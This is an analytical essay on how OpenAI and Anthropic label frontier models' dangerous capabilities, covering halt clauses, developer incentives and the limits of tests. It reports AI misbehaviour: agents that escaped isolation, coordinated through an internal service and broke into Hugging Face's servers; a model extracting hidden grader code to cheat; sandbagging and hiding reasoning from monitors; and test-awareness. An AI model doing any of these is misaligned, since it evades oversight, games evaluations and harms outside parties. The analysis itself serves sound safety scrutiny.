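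The pauses still delayed the work of OpenAI's research teams. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, said the teams would have to wait as long as it took to meet the new requirements. After the company announced on 18 August that its largest run was on hold, the run stayed paused for ten more days.

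### Did OpenAI follow its halt clause?

OpenAI's posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September did not mention the clause that requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI says in the system card that the framework required safeguards for internal use, and that it paused any work on Astra that lacked them.

Whether this was enough depends first on when the clause took effect. If it applied only once OpenAI had given Astra the label, it took effect on 1 September. OpenAI described its safeguards in the same post, so it could say it had already specified them and had nothing left to halt. On this reading, OpenAI complied, but the clause had no effect on Astra's development.

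OpenAI's compliance is more doubtful if the clause took effect on 7 August, as a precautionary approach would suggest. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the preceding weeks, which suggests that it was still working out the standard while some Astra training continued. It did not publish its aims for protection against misuse at the Critical level until 1 September. One could still argue that the security measures it announced on 7 August were the specification, and that work meeting them could continue.

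OpenAI therefore did not halt development in the ordinary sense. It largely followed the framework's separate rule on safeguards during development, which also covers models the company expects to reach Critical. That rule probably mattered more for safety, since an isolated and monitored training run is less dangerous than an unprotected one. But anyone relying on the text of the halt clause would have expected OpenAI to stop, and the company continued part of the work without explaining why the clause allowed it.

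Coverage at the time focused mostly on what would come next. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* argued that the bigger test was whether the next version of the framework would make the emergency safeguards permanent requirements. OpenAI could also use that version to specify whether a model that might be Critical triggers a halt, and which work may continue during one.

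### The label and the clearance in one post

In its post of 1 September, OpenAI announced that it had given Astra the Critical label and had found that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". Two days later it began releasing the model, but initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

The framework treats these as separate questions, with a report on each. According to the system card, the Safeguards Report informed both the advisory group's recommendation and the leaders' decision. OpenAI published a summary of the report without details that might help attackers.

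Staff had good reason to work on the label and the safeguards at the same time, as the framework intends. Waiting for the label first would have delayed useful protections without any benefit.

The combined announcement still made the decision harder to check. The public learned of Astra's label only once OpenAI had cleared the model for release, so outsiders could not examine the capability finding before the company had decided on the safeguards. A developer could avoid delaying a release by postponing the label until its safeguards were ready. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this with Astra, and its August warning is a point in its favour, but its framework sets no deadline for turning a preliminary finding into a label.

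Readers could also dispute the evidence for the finding on safeguards. OpenAI built tests, inspired by the Hugging Face break-in, that let a model attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. This was the failure that had worried OpenAI most. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried such an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did, which was a large improvement.

But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed on the day of the release that Astra was also better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. On 9 September, OpenAI added to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI still had not stated how sure it must be that its safeguards work, an omission ailabwatch had complained about in 2025.

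### Mythos 5, below the higher threshold

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Yet it judged that the model had not reached CB-2, the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

Both statements can be true because CB-2 does not cover help with known weapons. A model that saved a well-funded team months of work on a known pathogen would provide significant uplift, but it would not meet the threshold. It would meet the threshold if it enabled the same team to create something much deadlier that they could not have made otherwise.

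Anthropic had accepted that the help was significant and that capable actors could benefit from it. The finding therefore depended mainly on what those actors could make, which is the hardest part to test. Developers can't responsibly ask a team to build a new pathogen to find out whether a model helps, so they have to rely on indirect evidence and expert opinion.

OpenAI faced the same difficulty when it decided that Astra was below Critical in biology. It ran four tests that required a model to predict the properties or evolution of proteins and viruses. Three of the tests used unpublished experimental data. Astra missed every pass mark. It came closest in a test on a virus used in gene therapy, where it scored 0.528 and the pass mark was 0.600. Sol scored 0.529 on the same test. OpenAI called the pass marks preliminary and said they were difficult to set for three of the tests, but readers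 can still see how far Astra fell short.

Anthropic had also changed the CB-2 threshold shortly before applying it to Mythos 5. Version 3.3 of its policy took effect on 26 May, two weeks before the system card of 9 June. Anthropic said the revision would "better track the threat model of concern" and published a marked-up version showing the changes. A developer should be free to correct a poorly written threshold, but if it does so this close to a decision, it should also explain whether the model would have reached the old threshold.

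The burden of proof had also changed. Under the 2025 rule that led to ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic would have struggled to show that a model able to significantly help well-resourced attackers was far enough below the threshold.

A precautionary label is easier to apply at a lower threshold, where a developer has usually built the safeguards already or knows how to build them. At a higher threshold, the developer may have to delay the model while it works out which safeguards would be sufficient. OpenAI did not give Astra a precautionary Critical label in August, and Anthropic did not give Mythos 5 a precautionary CB-2 label in June, though both companies had been willing to apply precautionary labels one level lower.

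## What does a developer gain or lose from a higher label?

OpenAI had money at stake when it labelled Astra Critical, and so did Anthropic when it kept Mythos 5 below CB-2. A higher label can delay a product and make it more expensive to run, but it can also attract customers and staff. These effects matter most when the evidence is so unclear that a company could reasonably defend either label.

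### What a higher label costs

A higher label often hurts a developer most by delaying the model's release. The company can't sell the model while staff build and test the extra safeguards, and customers may go elsewhere. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annual revenue rose from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August 2026, and that much of the growth followed the release of GPT-5.6 five weeks earlier. If half of that increase came from the new model, a one-month delay would have postponed about $670 million in revenue. The loss in profit would have been smaller, because running the model costs money.

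A Critical label can slow research as well as sales. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra in September after an agent got around its network restrictions, and that the company said the pause did real harm to its competitive position. The agent's escape caused that pause, not a label, but a halt under the framework would also delay the company's work.

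Delaying a model can reduce a developer's lead over its competitors. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. In November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first phase of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that six weeks is a long time when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*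 (2026).

After release, the developer pays for monitoring, which adds about a fifth to the computing OpenAI uses for the work it monitors. The developer also loses some goodwill when its filters block harmless requests. Suppose customers send a million questions about computer security, 1,000 of them from attackers. A filter that catches 95% of the attackers' questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop 950 dangerous questions and 9,990 harmless ones, so more than 90% of the blocked questions would be harmless.

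Some customers also object to a developer keeping records of what they do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mentions data retention problems with Claude Fable among the reasons for Anthropic's weaker third quarter, although revenue still grew 45%. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models.

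Rivals and officials can also learn from a published label how far a developer has got. Stix and colleagues argue that companies have strategic reasons to conceal their progress from competitors. Official attention could do a developer more harm if Congress adopted Amodei's proposal to let a regulator ban the release of a model that it finds too dangerous. A developer's own statement that its model had reached a dangerous level would give the regulator an obvious reason to examine it.

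### What a higher label brings

A higher label can help a developer build a reputation for being careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says that customers sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei has an interest in telling this story, but skilled researchers are scarce enough that a company would plausibly change its behaviour to attract them.

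A higher label can also advertise a model's strength. A bank looking for flaws in its own software has good reason to want a model labelled Critical in cybersecurity. On its safety news page, OpenAI marks the announcement of GPT-6 Cyber as "Product". It sells the model only to approved customers, so it can earn money from the dangerous ability while keeping it from the general public. The label helps justify the identity checks and the product's special status.

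A higher label is less certain to protect a developer from later blame. Anthropic warned investors that people could sue it over harm caused by its models and that its insurance might be inadequate, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A developer that labelled a model dangerous and added safeguards could argue in court that it had taken reasonable care. But the label would also prove that the developer knew what the model could do, which would hurt its case if the safeguards were poor.

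### A model of the decision

A small model shows why a developer and the public might want different labels. It applies to a borderline case, in which staff could justify either one. Let C be what the higher label costs the developer, p the chance that the label prevents a serious harm, and L the size of that harm in dollars. Let s be the share of the harm that falls on the developer through lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price. A developer that considers only its own finances raises the label when

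C < p × s × L

Society bears the whole harm, so it would want the label raised when

C < p × L

Suppose, for illustration, that C = $200 million, p = 1%, L = $100 billion and s = 10%. Nobody has measured the real values. The developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $100 million, so it would decline. But society would avoid an expected $1 billion in harm, five times the cost. The developer and the public would disagree at any cost between $100 million and $1 billion, even if they agreed about every fact.

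Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the company's prospectus contains little about the risks to people other than investors. In the model's terms, a prospectus covers s × L, the $10 billion that investors need to know about, and leaves out the other $90 billion of harm in the example.

The developer's decision changes if other things change. The table keeps C at $200 million throughout.

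| Change to the example | What the developer expects to gain | Its decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | Declines |
| Stricter liability raises s to 25% | $250 million | Raises the label |
| Insurance pays four-fifths of the developer's losses, so s falls to 2% | $20 million | Declines |
| The label improves the developer's reputation by $150 million | $250 million | Raises the label |
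| p is only 0.1%, but the label brings $250 million in publicity | $260 million | Raises the label |

In the last row, the developer raises the label even though doing so is expected to spare society only $100 million of harm at a cost of $200 million. The same model can therefore produce labels that are too high as well as too low.

Insurance makes the developer less careful here because the insurer pays regardless of what the developer does. If the insurer charged much more for a model without safeguards, insurance could have the opposite effect. Liability is limited because a company can't pay more than it is worth. OpenAI estimates that a new pathogen of the kind covered by its Critical threshold in biology could kill millions of people. If the damage came to $10 trillion and the developer was worth $1 trillion, the developer could pay for at most a tenth of it.

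The model also counts C as a cost to society, although part of it may just be profit that moves to a competitor. If a rival earns $120 million of the $200 million instead, society loses only $80 million. That strengthens the public case for the higher label, but the developer still loses the full $200 million and so has no more reason to choose it.

The developer is also the one that estimates p. With the original numbers, raising the label is in its own interest if p is above 2%, but no existing test can reliably distinguish a 1.5% chance of catastrophe from a 2.5% chance. Managers could settle on the more convenient estimate without lying. However, this calculation leaves out conscience, and some managers may accept a loss to avoid contributing to a disaster.

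### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Competitors can also change p, the chance that OpenAI's safeguards prevent a disaster. If a rival sells an equally dangerous model without safeguards, an attacker can use that one instead. If this reduces p from 1% to 0.1%, society would expect to avoid $100 million of harm, and spending $200 million on the safeguards would no longer be worthwhile.

This is the best argument for the clause in OpenAI's framework that lets the company relax its safeguards when a rival has a High or Critical model without comparable ones. The label stays the same but becomes easier to comply with. OpenAI must confirm the rival's conduct, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and share information to show that its safeguards are still more protective than the rival's. The company says that keeping its safeguards more protective is meant to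 avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

Critics can reasonably object that the clause still permits a slower version of that race. If OpenAI blocked 95% of dangerous requests and a rival blocked 50%, OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective. If the rival then dropped to 30%, OpenAI could drop to 40%. Each reduction could seem to add little risk because OpenAI would be comparing it with a world that was already more dangerous. The condition on overall risk could prevent this, but only if OpenAI counted all the reductions together.

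The argument for the clause also holds only if a second poorly protected model adds little danger. It may add more, because the rival might fix or withdraw its model, and attackers would then still have OpenAI's.

OpenAI could find it hard to confirm what a rival is doing. In November 2026, it said that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, according to Free Press Journal. Unreleased models would be the hardest to check. The clause applies even if a rival has developed a dangerous system without releasing it, although OpenAI's April 2025 summary of the clause mentioned only releases.

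Even in an ordinary review of a model's safeguards, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". It could accept somewhat weaker safeguards because a competitor's are weak, without using the clause. OpenAI doesn't say how much weight the group gives this risk, or promise to announce when it affects a decision.

Shared standards would remove much of the reason for such exceptions. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI's argument that shared standards would avoid putting cautious developers "at a competitive disadvantage". Anthropic cited the same pressure from competitors when it dropped its pledge to pause.

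### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

The incentives also affect the people who assess the risks, especially if their managers have a product to launch. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm and designed countermeasures. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, says the newspaper linked the change to a reorganisation before OpenAI's planned sale of shares to the public.

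OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that the newspaper had not withdrawn its report and that OpenAI did not dispute its claim that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. She had at first repeated the newspaper's account without asking OpenAI for comment, which she acknowledged was a mistake.

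The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the new arrangement still counts as a team. According to an Italian report, Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at OpenAI to work on AI systems that improve themselves. He had joined from Anthropic only in February.

Splitting up the work could put specialists closer to the models they assess. It could also expose them to more pressure from colleagues who want to release a model, with no separate team to back them up. Nothing in these reports shows that the change led to a lower label. OpenAI labelled Astra Critical about a month later, which counts against the suspicion that the reorganisation lowered labels, though it might take longer than a month to affect decisions.

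### The charge that companies exaggerate

Other critics believe that AI companies overstate the danger to make their products seem powerful. Tech Trenches lists warnings issued around the time of a launch or a financing event. In 2019, OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full, when Amodei led the research team that built it. In June 2026, Anthropic published a warning about AI that builds its own successors three days after confidentially filing to sell shares. Amodei's first essay on slowing down came ten days before the launch of Claude Opus 5.5, and his second came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading.

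Some of the same people have been involved throughout this history. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Jack Clark, who publicly explained OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 in 2019, co-wrote Anthropic's warning seven years later.

The blog concedes that it can't prove anyone planned the timing. The dates are weak evidence, because these companies announce so much. If a company has one launch or financing event a month, evenly spaced, almost three-quarters of all days fall within eleven days of one. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of Amodei's second essay, but index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

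The author is more convincing when he says that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the six-week delay. Only the company knew the original date, and it will decide when its security is good enough to start. Anthropic had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where it warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce revenue. In November Amodei presented the delay as an example of responsible behaviour. Both descriptions can be accurate, but they show that a company can describe the same decision differently to investors and the public.

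Most of these examples are general warnings, not capability labels. A label is harder to inflate when the developer has to publish evidence for it. For example, the maintainers of the affected software could check whether the flaws Astra found were real. A precautionary label requires less proof, so it is easier to exaggerate.

### What would tell the two incentives apart?

Companies' public statements are a poor guide to which incentive is stronger. The State of AI, an industry commentary website, argues that the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus deserve more trust than earlier ones because a company is legally liable for what it tells investors. But liability also encourages lawyers to list every danger they can think of. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings quoted by CBS News, said that long lists of risks are common in such filings. Mowshowitz read the same prospectus and concluded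 that Anthropic was playing the danger down.

Independent testers could learn more by examining many models near the thresholds without knowing their labels, then checking which labels the developers had got wrong. If companies were avoiding costs, they would mostly err on the low side, particularly when the next level required safeguards they had not built. If they were seeking publicity, they would mostly err on the high side, in areas such as cybersecurity where the capability attracts customers and the safeguards are already in place. Errors in both directions, unrelated to cost or sales, would suggest that the tests were poor.

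There are too few labels near the higher thresholds to tell yet whether a developer's incentives affect its labels, and the known cases fit more than one explanation. OpenAI may have called Astra Critical because the evidence supported it, out of caution, or because the label would help sell a cybersecurity product. Anthropic may have kept Mythos 5 below CB-2 to avoid the drawbacks of a higher label, or because the model was in fact below that threshold.

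A developer has much the same financial reasons to prefer a low label whether that label is correct or wrong, so having those reasons is not evidence that the label is wrong. The reasons justify checking the label more carefully, but showing that it is wrong requires evidence about what the model can do.

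## Can the tests behind a label miss what a model can do?

A model that fails a test of a dangerous task may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it too few tries or poor tools. Failure is therefore weaker evidence than success, which shows that the model can do the task unless it cheated or recalled a published answer. Developers rely on failures whenever they find that a model is below a capability threshold, so a misleading failure can produce a label that is too low.

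### Ten failures in a row

Suppose testers give a model ten tries at breaking into a network, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the tries are independent, the chance of ten failures is

(1 − p)¹⁰

If a model fails a task in all ten attempts, testers can rule out, at 95% confidence, any success rate p that would make ten failures less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, so ten failures are compatible with a model that succeeds one time in four. For 30 failures, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 10%.

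| Tries, all failed | Highest success rate still compatible | Chance that a model with a 10% success rate fails every try |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 20 | 14% | 12% |
| 30 | 10% | 4% |
| 100 | 3% | under 0.01% |

An attacker may need only one success. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries (1 − 0.9²⁰). If a failed attempt does the attacker little harm, a model that looks unreliable in a test can still be dangerous.

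Real tests are often this small because long tasks are expensive. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview five runs at each shorter hacking challenge and ten at a simulated company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens per network run. To rule out a 1% success rate on the network, testers would need about 300 runs without a success, which could take up to 30 billion tokens.

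Small samples can also miss rare behaviour. In an AISI test described in OpenAI's system card for Astra, Astra worked on simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra still did so in 2 of 500. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would miss the behaviour about two times in three (0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 67%).

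All these calculations assume that the tries are independent. If a model fails for the same reason each time, 100 tries may reveal little more than ten. If that reason is a fault in the test software, fixing it could raise the success rate from zero to nearly 100%.

### One model, two scores

On the day OpenAI released Astra, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs reasoning tests, published two scores for it on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The model scored 62.7% with one test set-up and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal.

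The two set-ups differed in what information Astra could carry forward. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other set-up preserved Astra's private reasoning between requests and used compaction, which summarises a long history so that the model can continue without losing the earlier part.

The two headline scores came from different reasoning settings, but this explains very little of the gap. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 98.6% with the better memory set-up, so a tester using the standard set-up could not have closed the gap by choosing a higher setting. With the better memory, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off. The better memory set-up was also cheaper, at about $17,000 for the highest setting instead of $26,000.

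OpenAI had investigated the same problem in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that staff were puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, because the model had solved open mathematics problems. They found that the standard set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out the game again every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

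ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard set-up, since it allows a fair comparison between companies. But the higher score is the relevant one for a capability label. OpenAI's own tests should avoid underestimating a model this way, because they use the best supporting software available. Outside testers who run every model in the same generic software are more likely to underestimate it.

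AISI found a smaller gap in a test of hacking ability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the limit of 2.5 million tokens per task that AISI uses to compare models over time. AISI acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and it also solved the sixth on every attempt when the limit was removed.

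Developers may look harder for some of these faults than for others. OpenAI investigated Sol's puzzle score because it made a strong model look weak. A low score on a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons is good news for the company, so staff have less reason to suspect the software. Ordinary mistakes can also go unnoticed for a while. OpenAI misconfigured a group of health tests and corrected Astra's scores on them 19 days after publishing the results.

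### A newer version of the same model

A test result can be accurate when measured but outdated by the time the model is released. AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. The first checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and the newer one did so in 6 of 10.

On its own, this is weak evidence of improvement. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, a difference at least this large would occur about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). But the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs, which neither the earlier checkpoint nor any other model had ever done. A model with a 30% success rate would fail ten times in a row only about 3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation if AISI gave the earlier checkpoint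 a similar number of runs.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also distinguishes an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview from a much stronger April version. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what the most advanced AI can do.

OpenAI's rules could allow this error. Its framework covers small updates if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in ability, but staff may need to test an update to find out whether it does. If OpenAI has found a model to be below High, versions it fine-tunes or compresses from that model ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe their abilities have grown significantly. The Mythos results suggest a developer should at least repeat its automated tests on the version it intends to release.

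Outside testers don't always get the final version. METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra over three days.

### Eleven hours or more than 270

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol produced three very different results from the same runs. The test estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

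Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about METR's hidden grading tests. The estimate therefore depended on how METR scored these attempts (METR, 2026).

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
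|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is about five and a half years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Each way of scoring cheating has a different weakness. When METR counts cheating attempts as failures, it may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. When it leaves them out, it has no data for several of the long tasks that would reveal the most about a strong model. When it counts them as successes, it credits Sol with programming work that the model didn't do. Even so, finding a grader's hidden code takes some skill that an attacker could use.

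METR still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable judgement when the main test has failed, but the trend can't show whether a particular model has jumped ahead of it, which is one of the reasons for testing each model.

METR's tasks would have been too short to measure a horizon of 270 hours even if there had been no cheating. AISI has the same problem in cybersecurity. Even with the token limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that AISI rated at eight hours or more, the longest of which was rated at 12 hours. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

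When strong models all score near the maximum on a test, a developer can still avoid labeling them too low by giving a precautionary label to every model that passes. The problem is greater at the next threshold up, because without a harder test, the developer can't tell from the scores which models are close to it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness and usually measure it by checking the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

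Rates of test awareness were higher in Apollo's 2026 tests of Astra, which placed the model in six artificial settings to see whether it would deceive people or sabotage work. OpenAI reports that Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest reasoning setting, the rate was 50.6%. The models and tests were different from those in 2025, so the figures from the two years do not form a trend. Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against its alignment, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and there was so little time for testing.

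Models are less likely to suspect a test when it is more realistic, but Astra still did so more often than Sol in a test built from real work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding assistant. Astra's reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases, and Sol's did in 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, which a mixture of models had done.

Evaluation awareness mainly undermines tests of how a model tends to behave. A model that detects it is being tested may act more carefully than usual, which may lead the developer to give it too much access. A model may also act less carefully if it detects that the situation is simulated. Astra attacked outside targets in a test, and AISI could not tell whether it did so partly because it had detected that they were simulated. If so, the test is weaker evidence that Astra would attack real targets.

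Recognising a test affects a model's capability score less directly. It doesn't make the model worse at chemistry, so the score would fall only if the model also put in less effort.

### Failing on purpose

A model sandbags when it hides its ability by doing worse on a test than it could. OpenAI has shown that Astra can sandbag when testers instruct it to, without being caught even by monitors designed to detect it. These results show that OpenAI might not have noticed if the model had sandbagged in the tests behind Astra's labels, but they don't show that it did.

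Sandbagging is difficult to detect because a wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model made the mistake deliberately. Monitors therefore also read the model's written reasoning, but Astra can do more than earlier models without writing any. AISI's results suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have increased about tenfold. In one OpenAI test, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it write much less, and it occasionally escaped detection as a result. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide useful reasoning inside ordinary text on another subject.

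A lack of visible misbehaviour is therefore hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured by how obvious Sol's cheating was, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection.

OpenAI's framework lets staff deal with sandbagging either by using a testing method that overcomes it or by using "a conservative upper bound of the model's non-sandbagged evaluation results". The first option is better if such a method exists, but the rule doesn't name one.

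The second option depends on how well staff can detect sandbagging. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a pass mark of 60. The model answers 40 correctly, and monitors identify 15 of its wrong answers as deliberate. If staff count those 15 as correct, the score rises to 55, still below the mark. But if the monitors caught only half of the deliberate mistakes, the model made 30 of them and could have scored 70. An upper bound is conservative only if it also allows for the deliberate mistakes the monitors missed.

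OpenAI makes a similar correction when it counts refusals as correct answers in its biology tests. This is easier because a refusal is usually recognisable. Another weakness of the sandbagging rule is that staff will have no reason to apply it unless they suspect the model.

### When tests overstate the danger

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders, and the model starts with access to the network. It is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

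In biology, the best evidence that written tests overstate a model's usefulness comes from a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally filter dangerous requests.

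The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and let them choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers mainly wanted to know how many would complete three tasks central to making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

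Only nine people completed all three tasks, four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The result is therefore compatible with AI reducing the success rate by about three-quarters or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the lower rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They could not rule out an effect that might matter a great deal.

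Other results suggest that the models gave some help. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the last four of the trial's five tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. They later combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62.

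The trial is unusually relevant to OpenAI's High threshold in biology because one group had the internet but no AI, which is fairly close to the threshold's 2021 baseline. The other group could use models including Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had placed under ASL-3 safeguards that May as a precaution. Models of that generation already outperformed experts on some written biology tests, but they did not clearly increase the number of novices who finished the laboratory work.

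Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. In the DNA task, the models often recommended incorrect sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like.

Hong and colleagues' result does not show that the precautionary labels of 2025 were too high, and they warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, so a more skilled user might have got more help. But the researchers also provided a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks, whereas a real attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials and carry out the whole process.

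Models have also changed since the trial. The newest one it included, Claude Opus 4.1, became available to participants on 18 August 2025, four days before the trial ended and more than a year before OpenAI released Astra. The trial therefore can't settle whether OpenAI's precautionary label for Astra in biology is too high.

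## Do labels match what models have done outside the tests?

Readers can also check a label against what models have done to real computer systems and in real work. The public record is detailed enough for this in two areas. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026. In AI research, OpenAI and Anthropic have described how much of their own work their models now do.

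### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack on a practice target. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other.

Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other were among those 198. Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages in an internal software service, which they used as a message board. Some then got onto the internet, and the agents began to attack Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on its production servers, took control of parts of its infrastructure and copied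 private data.

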